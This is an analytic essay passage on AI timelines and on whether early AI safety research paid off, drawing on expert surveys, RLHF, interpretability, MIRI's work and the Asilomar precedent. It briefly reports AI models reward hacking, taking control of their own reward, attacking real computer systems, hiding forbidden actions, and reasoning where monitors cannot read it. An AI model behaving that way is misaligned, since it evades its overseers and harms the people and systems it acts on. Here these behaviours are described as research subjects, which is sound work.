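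16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

By age four, a child has taken in about as much raw data through sight alone as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes that text holds only a narrow and abstract part of what people know, and that no system can reach human level by training on text alone.

LeCun's byte count is right, but it proves less than he thinks. Much of what the eye sends is repetition, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. His JEPA design learns from video by discarding details it can't predict, so he evidently agrees that most of those bytes don't matter. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still learn to reason and to find their way around a house. Their example shows that the number of bytes is a poor guide to what can be learned, though it doesn't show that text is enough,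 because they still have touch, hearing and a body to move. The leading models also work with images as well as text, so an argument about text alone no longer fully applies to them.

Bugaud's results suggest another reply. Language models of the same general kind went from near-total failure in the radial arm maze to complete success, so he thinks the weakness comes from their training and scale rather than their design. LeCun could answer that he expects them to do well in worlds made of text, like this maze. Shi and colleagues' results are harder for him to dismiss, because their models had to act on visual input. But those results partly support him, since the models were better at planning than at judging where things were.

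The DoNews report links his view with a paper by Tom Zahavy of DeepMind, who argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that AI should gain a physical intuition for reality in simulated worlds before it derives formulas or writes code. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month without ever having had a body, so advanced mathematics doesn't seem to depend on having one.

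Robots are LeCun's strongest evidence. One of Yudkowsky's experts had thought dishwashers would be too hard for robots in the near future, and in 2026 training robots to load one safely, or to iron, was still difficult and expensive, according to tportal. Ingmar Posner, who leads a robotics laboratory at Oxford, thinks robots will need models that understand cause and effect. Weak motors, clumsy hands and high prices also hold robots back, so their absence from people's homes is not a pure test of what AI understands. However, rats get by without expensive hardware, and their brains weigh only a few grams.

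LeCun expects the gap to close eventually. He left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised about a billion dollars to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. He says the company's models can already pick out physically impossible events in videos, and he hopes to deploy its technology in industry in 2027.

### Abilities out of order

Alexander's two ladders from rat to Einstein had the same order but different spacing. People who wanted to wait for rat-level AI assumed that order too, but AI has not followed it. GPT-3 could write an essay in 2020, but no language model matched Bugaud's estimates for rats in a text-based maze until 2026. By the end of that year, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while LeCun could still plausibly deny that any robot was as capable as a rat. Kelly's view that intelligence is not a single quantity has held up better than either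 ladder.

The order makes sense in hindsight. Language models start with the products of human culture. Mathematics and programming are also easy to practise, because a computer can easily check a proof or run a program millions of times. It is harder to check whether a robot has put away glasses without chipping them. A rat doesn't need algebra, but it inherits a body and brain that evolution shaped for moving around.

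"Animal level" is therefore a poor signal for when to begin safety work. People who had promised in 2015 to start when machines matched rats could have started in the spring of 2026 if they accepted Bugaud's comparison, but would still be waiting if they preferred LeCun's. They could argue indefinitely about which test counted. Yudkowsky predicted such disputes over any warning sign that people hadn't defined beforehand.

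Even an agreed signal that AI had reached rat level would come too late if machines acquire a rat's physical skills last, because they would already be able to write programs and prove theorems. Waiting was attractive mainly because of the interval between rat level and human level, which is 34 years even on Alexander's second scale. In this case there may be no interval. A robot that could cope in an unfamiliar building would have overcome one of the last limits on AI, and that would be a poor time to begin asking how to control it.

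LeCun's supporters can reply that the missing abilities are the ones that matter for catastrophe. An AI that can't repair a power line depends on people to keep its computers running, which is a real obstacle if it tries to do without them. This dependence offers less protection against the dangers behind Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and automated research, since a model can advise a weapon-maker or automate AI research without doing physical work.

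The uneven order in which AI gained abilities also weakens part of the case for starting early. Alexander had used evidence from brains and evolution to argue that the step from rat to human was short. AI learned mathematics without first matching a rat's abilities, so that evidence is now of little use for estimating how much time is left. The case does not depend on it, because when abilities arrive in an unexpected order, it is less certain where the danger begins.

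Ord's point about nearsightedness also gains some support. A researcher who spent 2015 designing safeguards for a robot with rat-level cognition would have prepared for a machine that still doesn't exist, and could have contributed little to the safety of one that learned from the internet and talked. Anyone who thinks early work was worthwhile has to show that some of it remained useful even though AI developed in this unexpected way.

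## What surveys and forecasts show

Animals turned out to be a poor guide to timing, but people in 2015 also had expert forecasts. Alexander's figure of 25 years until human-level AI came from a survey that Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. Those who wanted to wait could argue that 25 years was plenty of time, while Alexander thought it was too little.

### The survey behind 2040

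Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how good or bad such a machine's long-run effects would be. They approached about 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
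|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The second group, whose members had come to Oxford to discuss building general AI, supplied 72 of the 170 replies and so strongly influenced the overall date of 2040. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts in AI. Those 29 gave a median date of 2050 and thought a catastrophe was a third as likely as the second group did.

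Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, to find out whether they held different views, but only three then responded.

People who quoted the survey usually quoted the 50% date. The median date for a 10% chance was 2022, seven years after Alexander's post, and the median for a 90% chance was 2075. Anyone who trusted the survey enough to say that AI was 25 years away also had reason to prepare for it to arrive in seven. Cotton-Barratt thought people would neglect this early case.

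Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Experts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language. At a fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2006, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

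### Surveys of published researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four larger surveys of people who have published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they are interested in general AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which took place in 2016, just after Ng and LeCun made their remarks. The survey drew 352 responses, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

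*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the surveys of 2022 and 2023, which had response rates of 17% and 15%. Grace's team sets a higher threshold than Müller and Bostrom did, since unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

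The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its response rate as 10%.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | Years away | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
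| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

In 2016, the wider field expected a much longer wait than Alexander did, and it kept that view for years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in 2019, found a 50% date of 2060. Some of the 2016 respondents answered again in that survey, and their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, though so few took part that the change may have been chance. Grace's date then moved 13 years earlier over the fourteen months in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Researchers revised their forecasts after the new systems were in public use, so anyone relying on those forecasts for advance warning would have received none.

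In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should give safety research more priority. The share rose to 68% in 2022, while the forecast date hardly changed. In 2023 it rose only to 70%, although the forecast date moved much earlier. Shorter timelines therefore can't explain most of the rise, although only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022.

The question covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so a respondent could want more of it without caring about human-level AI. Other questions concerned Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other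 problems. Alexander's commenters took a similar position in 2015.

### How far forecasts have moved

Public forecasts have moved even further. In January 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, put the first general AI system in 2055, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). By June 2025 the median was 2033, so the expected wait had fallen from 33 years to 8. Ord cites a longer series, compiled by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in which the wait fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Only five years of that drop came from time passing, and the rest came from forecasters changing their minds.

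The AI policy researcher Helen Toner noticed that "short" and "long" AI timelines have changed meaning. As Ord summarises her essay, a short timeline before ChatGPT meant 10 to 20 years, and people who held one argued for starting work at once because preparation might take that long. A long timeline meant no sign of human-level AI in the next 30 years, which made work on controlling it premature. Now a short timeline can mean less than five years, and many people known for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, the forecast once used to argue for starting early.

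Ord's median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives by 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2126. He thinks a single date hides how much forecasters agree. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for forecasting early arrival, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. People who stress the danger of the next few years and people who say that AI will probably take longer may therefore be describing different parts of the same probability distribution.

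Forecasters still disagree substantially about when advanced AI will arrive. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put the median expert's date for general AI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 2047. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. By this they mean AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world. The institute's experts were forecasting a harder milestone, the date when most of the panel would agree that AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.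 The different definitions explain some of the 23-year gap between the experts' date and the team's, but probably not all of it.

Alexander's early estimate of 2040 looks more plausible now than it did in 2016. He took it from a small survey with too many enthusiasts, but Ord's median is close to it, and the forecasts in Grace's far larger surveys have moved 19 years towards it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034.

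### Why the dates are unreliable

In Grace's 2023 survey, the forecast dates for machines that could do every task and machines that could do every job were 69 years apart. They ought to be nearly the same, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ, though the respondents asked about jobs had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver. A smaller difference, in how the question was phrased, also had a large effect. The half of respondents who named the year by which a given probability would be reached implied a wait of 17 years for machines that could do every task, while those who gave the probability for a given year implied 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting curves to the answers and combining the curves both require judgement.

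Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are at least as sensitive to the wording of the question. In 2023, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Portfolio reports that the median on the general version rose from 5% to 10% by the end of 2024. Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. They also found that college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. These figures show that concern is common among AI researchers, but they are too unstable to use as measured probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis.

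Survey results also depend on who responds. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group that included many junior AI professionals. Half the group expected machines that could do every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Grace's surveys are less open to selection bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitations don't mention risk, and that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median for extinction as everyone else. But researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less.

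Experts' record on narrower questions is also weak. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list the tasks that respondents expected to take AI longest. Respondents expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a new house and 27 before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They misjudged both the date and the order. Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026, three years after the survey, when robots still struggled to load dishwashers.

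Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. Similarly, in the spring of 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

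Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmark scores in 2025, though they underestimated revenue. For 15 of 18 tasks in Grace's 2016 survey, the expected dates were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody can yet check forecasts of general AI against the event. They take some reassurance from the agreement among surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people behind all three saw the same new systems and could read one another's forecasts.

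### Was there plenty of time?

The surveys asked when machines would match or surpass people at most or all work. AI can need safety work long before then, though both sides in 2015 tended to treat that date as the deadline. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general intelligence may be dangerous in cyberattacks, biological research or persuasion.

Practical safety work became necessary six to nine years after Alexander answered the objection about rats in 2016, depending on which event counts. In 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and developers had to keep a system that could talk about almost anything from helping people do harm. By 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first plans for models with dangerous abilities. In 2025, METR reported o3's reward hacking. Researchers in 2016, by contrast, had expected human-level AI in 45 years.

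Defenders of waiting can fairly reply that none of these problems was a catastrophe, and that companies dealt with them once they had real systems to study. LeCun's estimate of a few decades could still be right for AI that matches people at everything. But the record is evidence against Ng's suggestion that the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and against the assumption that there was nothing to prepare for sooner if human-level AI was far off.

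Six to nine years is also not much time to train specialists. A student who began a five-year doctorate on AI safety in 2016 would have finished about a year before ChatGPT came out. One who waited for ChatGPT would finish around the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human researchers that year, while the institute's median date for general AI is more than two decades later.

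## What became of safety research begun early

A doctorate in AI safety begun in 2016 is a head start only if its subject still matters when the student finishes. Alexander's commenters doubted that it would, and eleven years later their doubts can be checked against the record.

### Turing and the punch cards

The commenters gave the example of Alan Turing, who in 1945 understood computers about as well as anyone alive, yet whose best advice on hacking might have been to lock up the punch cards. Even a genius could not have foreseen networks, passwords or software written by strangers. On this view, AI researchers in 2015 knew as little about the machines they hoped to make safe as Turing did about later computers.

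In its 2015 review *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell conceded that other people might do the most important work once the danger was close and easier to understand, which would make early efforts redundant or inefficient. It still favoured starting early, partly because a mature research field might take years to build.

The history of early work on computer security weakens the commenters' argument. In September 1945 Claude Shannon, a Bell Labs mathematician whom Turing had met in 1943, finished a classified report on the mathematics of secrecy. He proved that no amount of computing can break a cipher whose random key is as long as the message, stays secret and is never reused. He also described two principles of cipher design that engineers still follow. His work doesn't stop a hacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password.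 But it solved part of the problem in a lasting way, because he reasoned about messages and keys in general rather than about the equipment of his day.

Alexander relied on the same distinction when he replied that some problems affect many kinds of mind. He wrote that he would be extraordinarily surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal mathematical decision-making. GPT-3 made that look possible in 2020, because it learned simply by predicting text. Within two years, though, developers were using reinforcement learning to turn such models into products.

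His three examples have turned out very differently. The first was wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. It is a form of reward hacking, which is still a problem for developers.

The second example, the extravagant promise, has mattered least so far. An agent that multiplies probability by reward will value a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^15 units at a million units, but language models don't choose their answers by this calculation. Strangers do manipulate them, but usually with misleading instructions rather than promises of enormous rewards.

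The third was the order taken too literally. Alexander pointed out that a robot forbidden to let people come to harm through its inaction might have to take over the government and ban cigarettes. GiveWell repeats Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the Solar System into a computer because its only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis and did nothing of the kind. Models that learn from human writing can usually identify what people mean by a request. The literalness now appears mostly in training, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, whether or not the developers wanted it. GiveWell had recognized in 2015 that the main danger was a machine pursuing a flawed goal too intensely, rather than one misunderstanding its instructions.

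Of the three predictions, one was good, one was poor and one was half right, which is a better result than in the punch card case. Judging whether anyone could make progress on such problems early requires looking at what became of the research.

### Learning from human preferences

It is hard to write a formula that scores how well a robot has scrambled an egg, but most people can say which of two attempts was better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a practical way to train AI on such judgements. They cited Bostrom's and Russell's worries about misaligned goals as part of their motivation.

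An agent first tries things in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. The agent then trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips for the person to compare. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the model assumes that:

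chance that the person prefers A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The predicted chance is 73% if A's total is one point higher and 95% if it is three points higher. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Because people make mistakes, the researchers also assumed that one choice in ten was random.

The method needed little human time. Contractors with no special training made 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task, at three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took less than an hour of feedback. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback, although they did not know how to write a reward function for one. They found that the agent exploited flaws in the reward model unless people kept supplying comparisons during training.

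These agents played Atari games and moved simulated limbs, and none came near the general abilities of a rat. Yet the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later worked on much more capable language models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on costly human judgements was impractical. He tried it on language models that year, but the prototype was too weak to pursue. Colleagues completed a first version in 2019, and others at OpenAI then developed it for commercial use. His original schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which appeared five years after the first paper.

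Researchers still use reward models that learn from human feedback, and still struggle with their faults. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) lists these models among today's automatic evaluators, alongside programs that check mathematics and language models that act as judges. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) warns that training too much against a reward model makes answers worse in the opinion of the people it is supposed to represent. It also describes a later alternative, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers using written principles and so needs fewer human labels.

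Not all of this came from worry about future AI. Christiano and colleagues cite about a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012. Their main contribution was to make this approach work with large neural networks.

The method did not solve alignment either. Christiano, one of its inventors, always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't reward good behaviour if they can't tell what an action will lead to. By November 2026 he was giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He wanted them to pause work on better frontier algorithms until alignment and security had caught up.

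### Five problems for a cleaning robot

A year before the preference experiments, Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to make AI safety respectable among working engineers with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They were from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and thought that talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation. They wanted problems that people could test on the systems of 2016, and illustrated five of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

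| Problem | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a stray phone because nobody has time to check each item |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Changed surroundings | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

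The most lasting result was a shared way of describing failures. *Proof-of-Use* credits the 2016 paper with systematically presenting reward hacking as a central safety problem, and studies a new form of it in which AI research agents game their rewards through how they use tools. In 2017 a DeepMind team built a set of tiny simulated worlds to test for such faults. In one, an agent whose job is to water tomatoes can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in these worlds, which had been designed for an earlier kind of AI.

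Research on side effects has produced fewer results. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, discussed penalising a robot for any difference between the present state of the world and the starting state, but noted that such a robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. Another proposal was to limit how precisely the robot can control its surroundings, measured in bits. But by this measure, a robot with a button that can cut power to a million homes has only one bit of control. The paper presented these ideas as preliminary, and no general penalty for side effects has become a standard part of training language models.

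The 2016 list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong. This is natural for engineers, but it largely leaves out who decides to use a system and who checks on it afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 definitions with real cases and looked for aspects of each that existing frameworks handled badly.

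A list from 2015 offers a rough test of whether people could have picked the right subjects in advance. That August, GiveWell published five research areas suggested by Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who both later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. They proposed teaching machines values without writing them out by hand, making machines better at judging their own uncertainty, making their decisions easier to understand, keeping them reliable in new settings, and improving their user interfaces. The first proposal, on values, describes the preference work of 2017 quite well, and the third, on understanding decisions, became one of the largest branches of safety research. It helped that Amodei later did and managed some of this research himself.

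### Looking inside networks

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Many researchers had tried it for scientific reasons, but Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, did more than most to make it a branch of AI safety. By 2017 he and his colleagues at Google were publishing pictures that showed what activated each part of an image-recognition network. He continued this work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where his team turned to language models. The team's early papers, listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, include a mathematical framework for transformers from December 2021 and a study of why networks represent unrelated concepts in a single neuron.

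Alexander describes what came next in *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Researchers had hoped to find one neuron for each concept, such as cats, but networks don't work that way. In 2023 they made progress by looking at combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Because 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs, a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers trained smaller AIs to sort out the combinations, with encouraging results on a network of 512 neurons.

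The hope faded in 2024 and 2025. Methods that worked on toy networks failed on real ones, and different teams mapped the same model differently. A combination that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text with no religious content. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did at least as well as the maps.

Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, responded by giving up on reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team would now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

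Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work and now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking". Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable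 enough to be the main defence.

The abandoned interpretability project trained the people and produced many of the methods that developers turned to when written reasoning became less trustworthy. A sceptic could fairly call the decade a failure, since nobody achieved the original aim, but the work is a good example of Ord's earlier argument that early research might be valuable mainly for its effect on later work.

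The original aim may still be achievable, too. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports on an October essay by Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old and fairly small language model. After studying a random sample of 500 with the help of modern AI, he now thinks about 70% of them have one main meaning. Nanda objects that a neuron with an innocent meaning could still play a part in a harmful plan when it fires together with others. If Cammarata's method works on the largest models, it will also support the argument made in 2015 that later researchers would have better tools.

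### Proofs about minds nobody could build

The earliest of these programmes has the weakest technical record. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 under another name, with the stated mission of creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A participant in the forum discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) remembers asking Yudkowsky in 2011 whether an AI would simply rebel against its constraints, as teenagers do. Yudkowsky answered that people should not build a humanlike AI at all, but should invent a completely different design that they could prove things about.

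This ambition led to difficult mathematics. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely, and the successor will act only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first AI must then be sure that whatever its successor proves is true. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. The AI could fully trust only a successor that reasoned from weaker assumptions than its own, so the assumptions would weaken with each generation. In 2016 MIRI researchers made progress on the related question of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

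They also worked on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. In one problem, two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so standard theory recommends betrayal. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argued in 2017 that a program should choose as though it were deciding for every copy of itself, and so should cooperate. The question is less hypothetical now that companies run thousands of copies of the same model. But developers don't program a decision theory into a language model, just as they don't program in the rules of grammar.

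In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping new research private by default, which made its later work hard for others to use or criticise. At the end of 2020 it acknowledged that a research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book was part of this public communication effort.

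The punch-card analogy fits this line of work best. Researchers prepared for AI built from explicit logic, but developers ended up training it on data from the internet. Some of MIRI's concepts lasted longer than its theorems. For example, developers still use its word "corrigible" for an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off.

Early safety research probably had its largest effect on people. One participant in the 2023 discussion denied that the community had been unprepared, and credited twenty years of groundwork by MIRI's circle and the effective altruism movement with getting leading researchers, newspapers and the British government to take the danger seriously within months of ChatGPT's release. The claim is hard to test because ChatGPT would have alarmed some people anyway, though someone still had to have the arguments ready. By May 2026 governments were involved in planning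 safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of the second international meeting that Singapore had organised for that purpose.

### Did early work make things worse?

The most uncomfortable objection comes from people who take the danger seriously. They suspect that early safety work brought it closer.

Part of the charge concerns training with human feedback, which made chatbots polite and useful enough to sell. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently lacked this training and behaved so badly that it seemed commercially useless. Christiano thought that training a model to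 imitate good conversations would have worked almost as well. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had made a capable model easy for anyone to use when few people realised how good such models had become.

They disagreed less once they estimated the numbers. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic said eight to sixteen, because much of the new money went directly into the race for general AI. If human feedback accounts for half of that effect, it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks on the critic's figures. These are all guesses, and Christiano helped invent the method, but even the higher figure is small compared with the five years between the first paper and ChatGPT.

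The other part of the charge is more serious. Worry about AI helped to create some of the companies that now lead its development. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, eight times what it gave MIRI that year. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Another commenter on Christiano's post thought the real harm came from safety-minded people helping to train language models, and that human feedback was a side issue.

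An episode from 2022 shows why the size of the effect is hard to judge. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* repeats Amodei's account that he decided that summer not to release a powerful model because he was worried about the risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. On one reading, holding back achieves little because somebody else will soon build the same thing. The critic would answer that OpenAI and Anthropic don't count as independent inventors, because many of the people at Anthropic had developed the same methods while working at OpenAI. Google had invented the transformer and had chatbots of its own, so a race seems likely even without either company, though nobody knows how much later it would have started.

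If a few worried researchers could change the pace of AI by founding companies, then what people did in 2015 mattered a great deal, so this objection doesn't support the view that early work was futile. It is a reason to be careful about which work to start, especially safety work that also makes AI more capable.

### The biologists who stopped

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from different organisms, including a virus that causes tumours in animals. Berg planned to put such DNA into bacteria that live in the human gut, but postponed this after colleagues warned him that it might spread. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched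 to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into official guidelines in 1976.

The meeting also prompted researchers to breed a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. It was awkward to use. When years of experiments revealed none of the feared dangers, the institutes relaxed the rules and scientists needed the strain less.

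Berg and his colleagues acted seven years before human insulin, the first drug made with recombinant DNA, went on sale in the United States. They did not wait for harm to be demonstrated, but their task was much easier because the technique already existed. They knew which experiments worried them, and they could borrow containment methods from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs.

AI research shows a similar pattern. The safety work of 2016 and 2017 dealt with weak learning systems that already existed, and much of it carried over to far stronger ones. Little of the mathematics from MIRI's early work, which concerned machines that nobody knew how to build, has proved useful for the machines built since. Technical research seems to have become worth starting once there was a working technique to study, which in AI was many years before any machine could navigate a maze as well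 as a rat.

The comparison with recombinant DNA research has limits. In 1975 most researchers in that field depended on a few public funders, who could enforce the rules, and no company had billions of dollars at stake. The pause lasted less than a year. AI researchers met at Asilomar in January 2017 and agreed on a list of principles, but no funder could impose them on the companies that later led the field.

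Biologists still disagree about whether their precautions were needed. The feared epidemic never came, but that would be expected whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later decided that the precautions had been a waste of time.

### The history nobody can see

These histories cannot show what early AI safety work achieved, because that would require comparing the present with a world in which the same people started in 2022, and nobody can observe that world. The cases are also a biased sample. People remember the 2017 paper because it led to ChatGPT, and they have forgotten most of the research that led nowhere. In a related point about hindsight, a participant in the 2023 discussion said that people could have prepared diligently for any number of futures that did not happen.

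Christiano argues that his work on training AI with human feedback did little to speed up AI, because somebody would have developed the method sooner or later. But if others would have invented it almost as soon, the early start can't have done much for safety either. He defends the work on the grounds that researchers had to try the simple method before they could study how it fails, and that several more ambitious proposals need the same machinery. A few years' lead could matter for that research even if the invention was inevitable.

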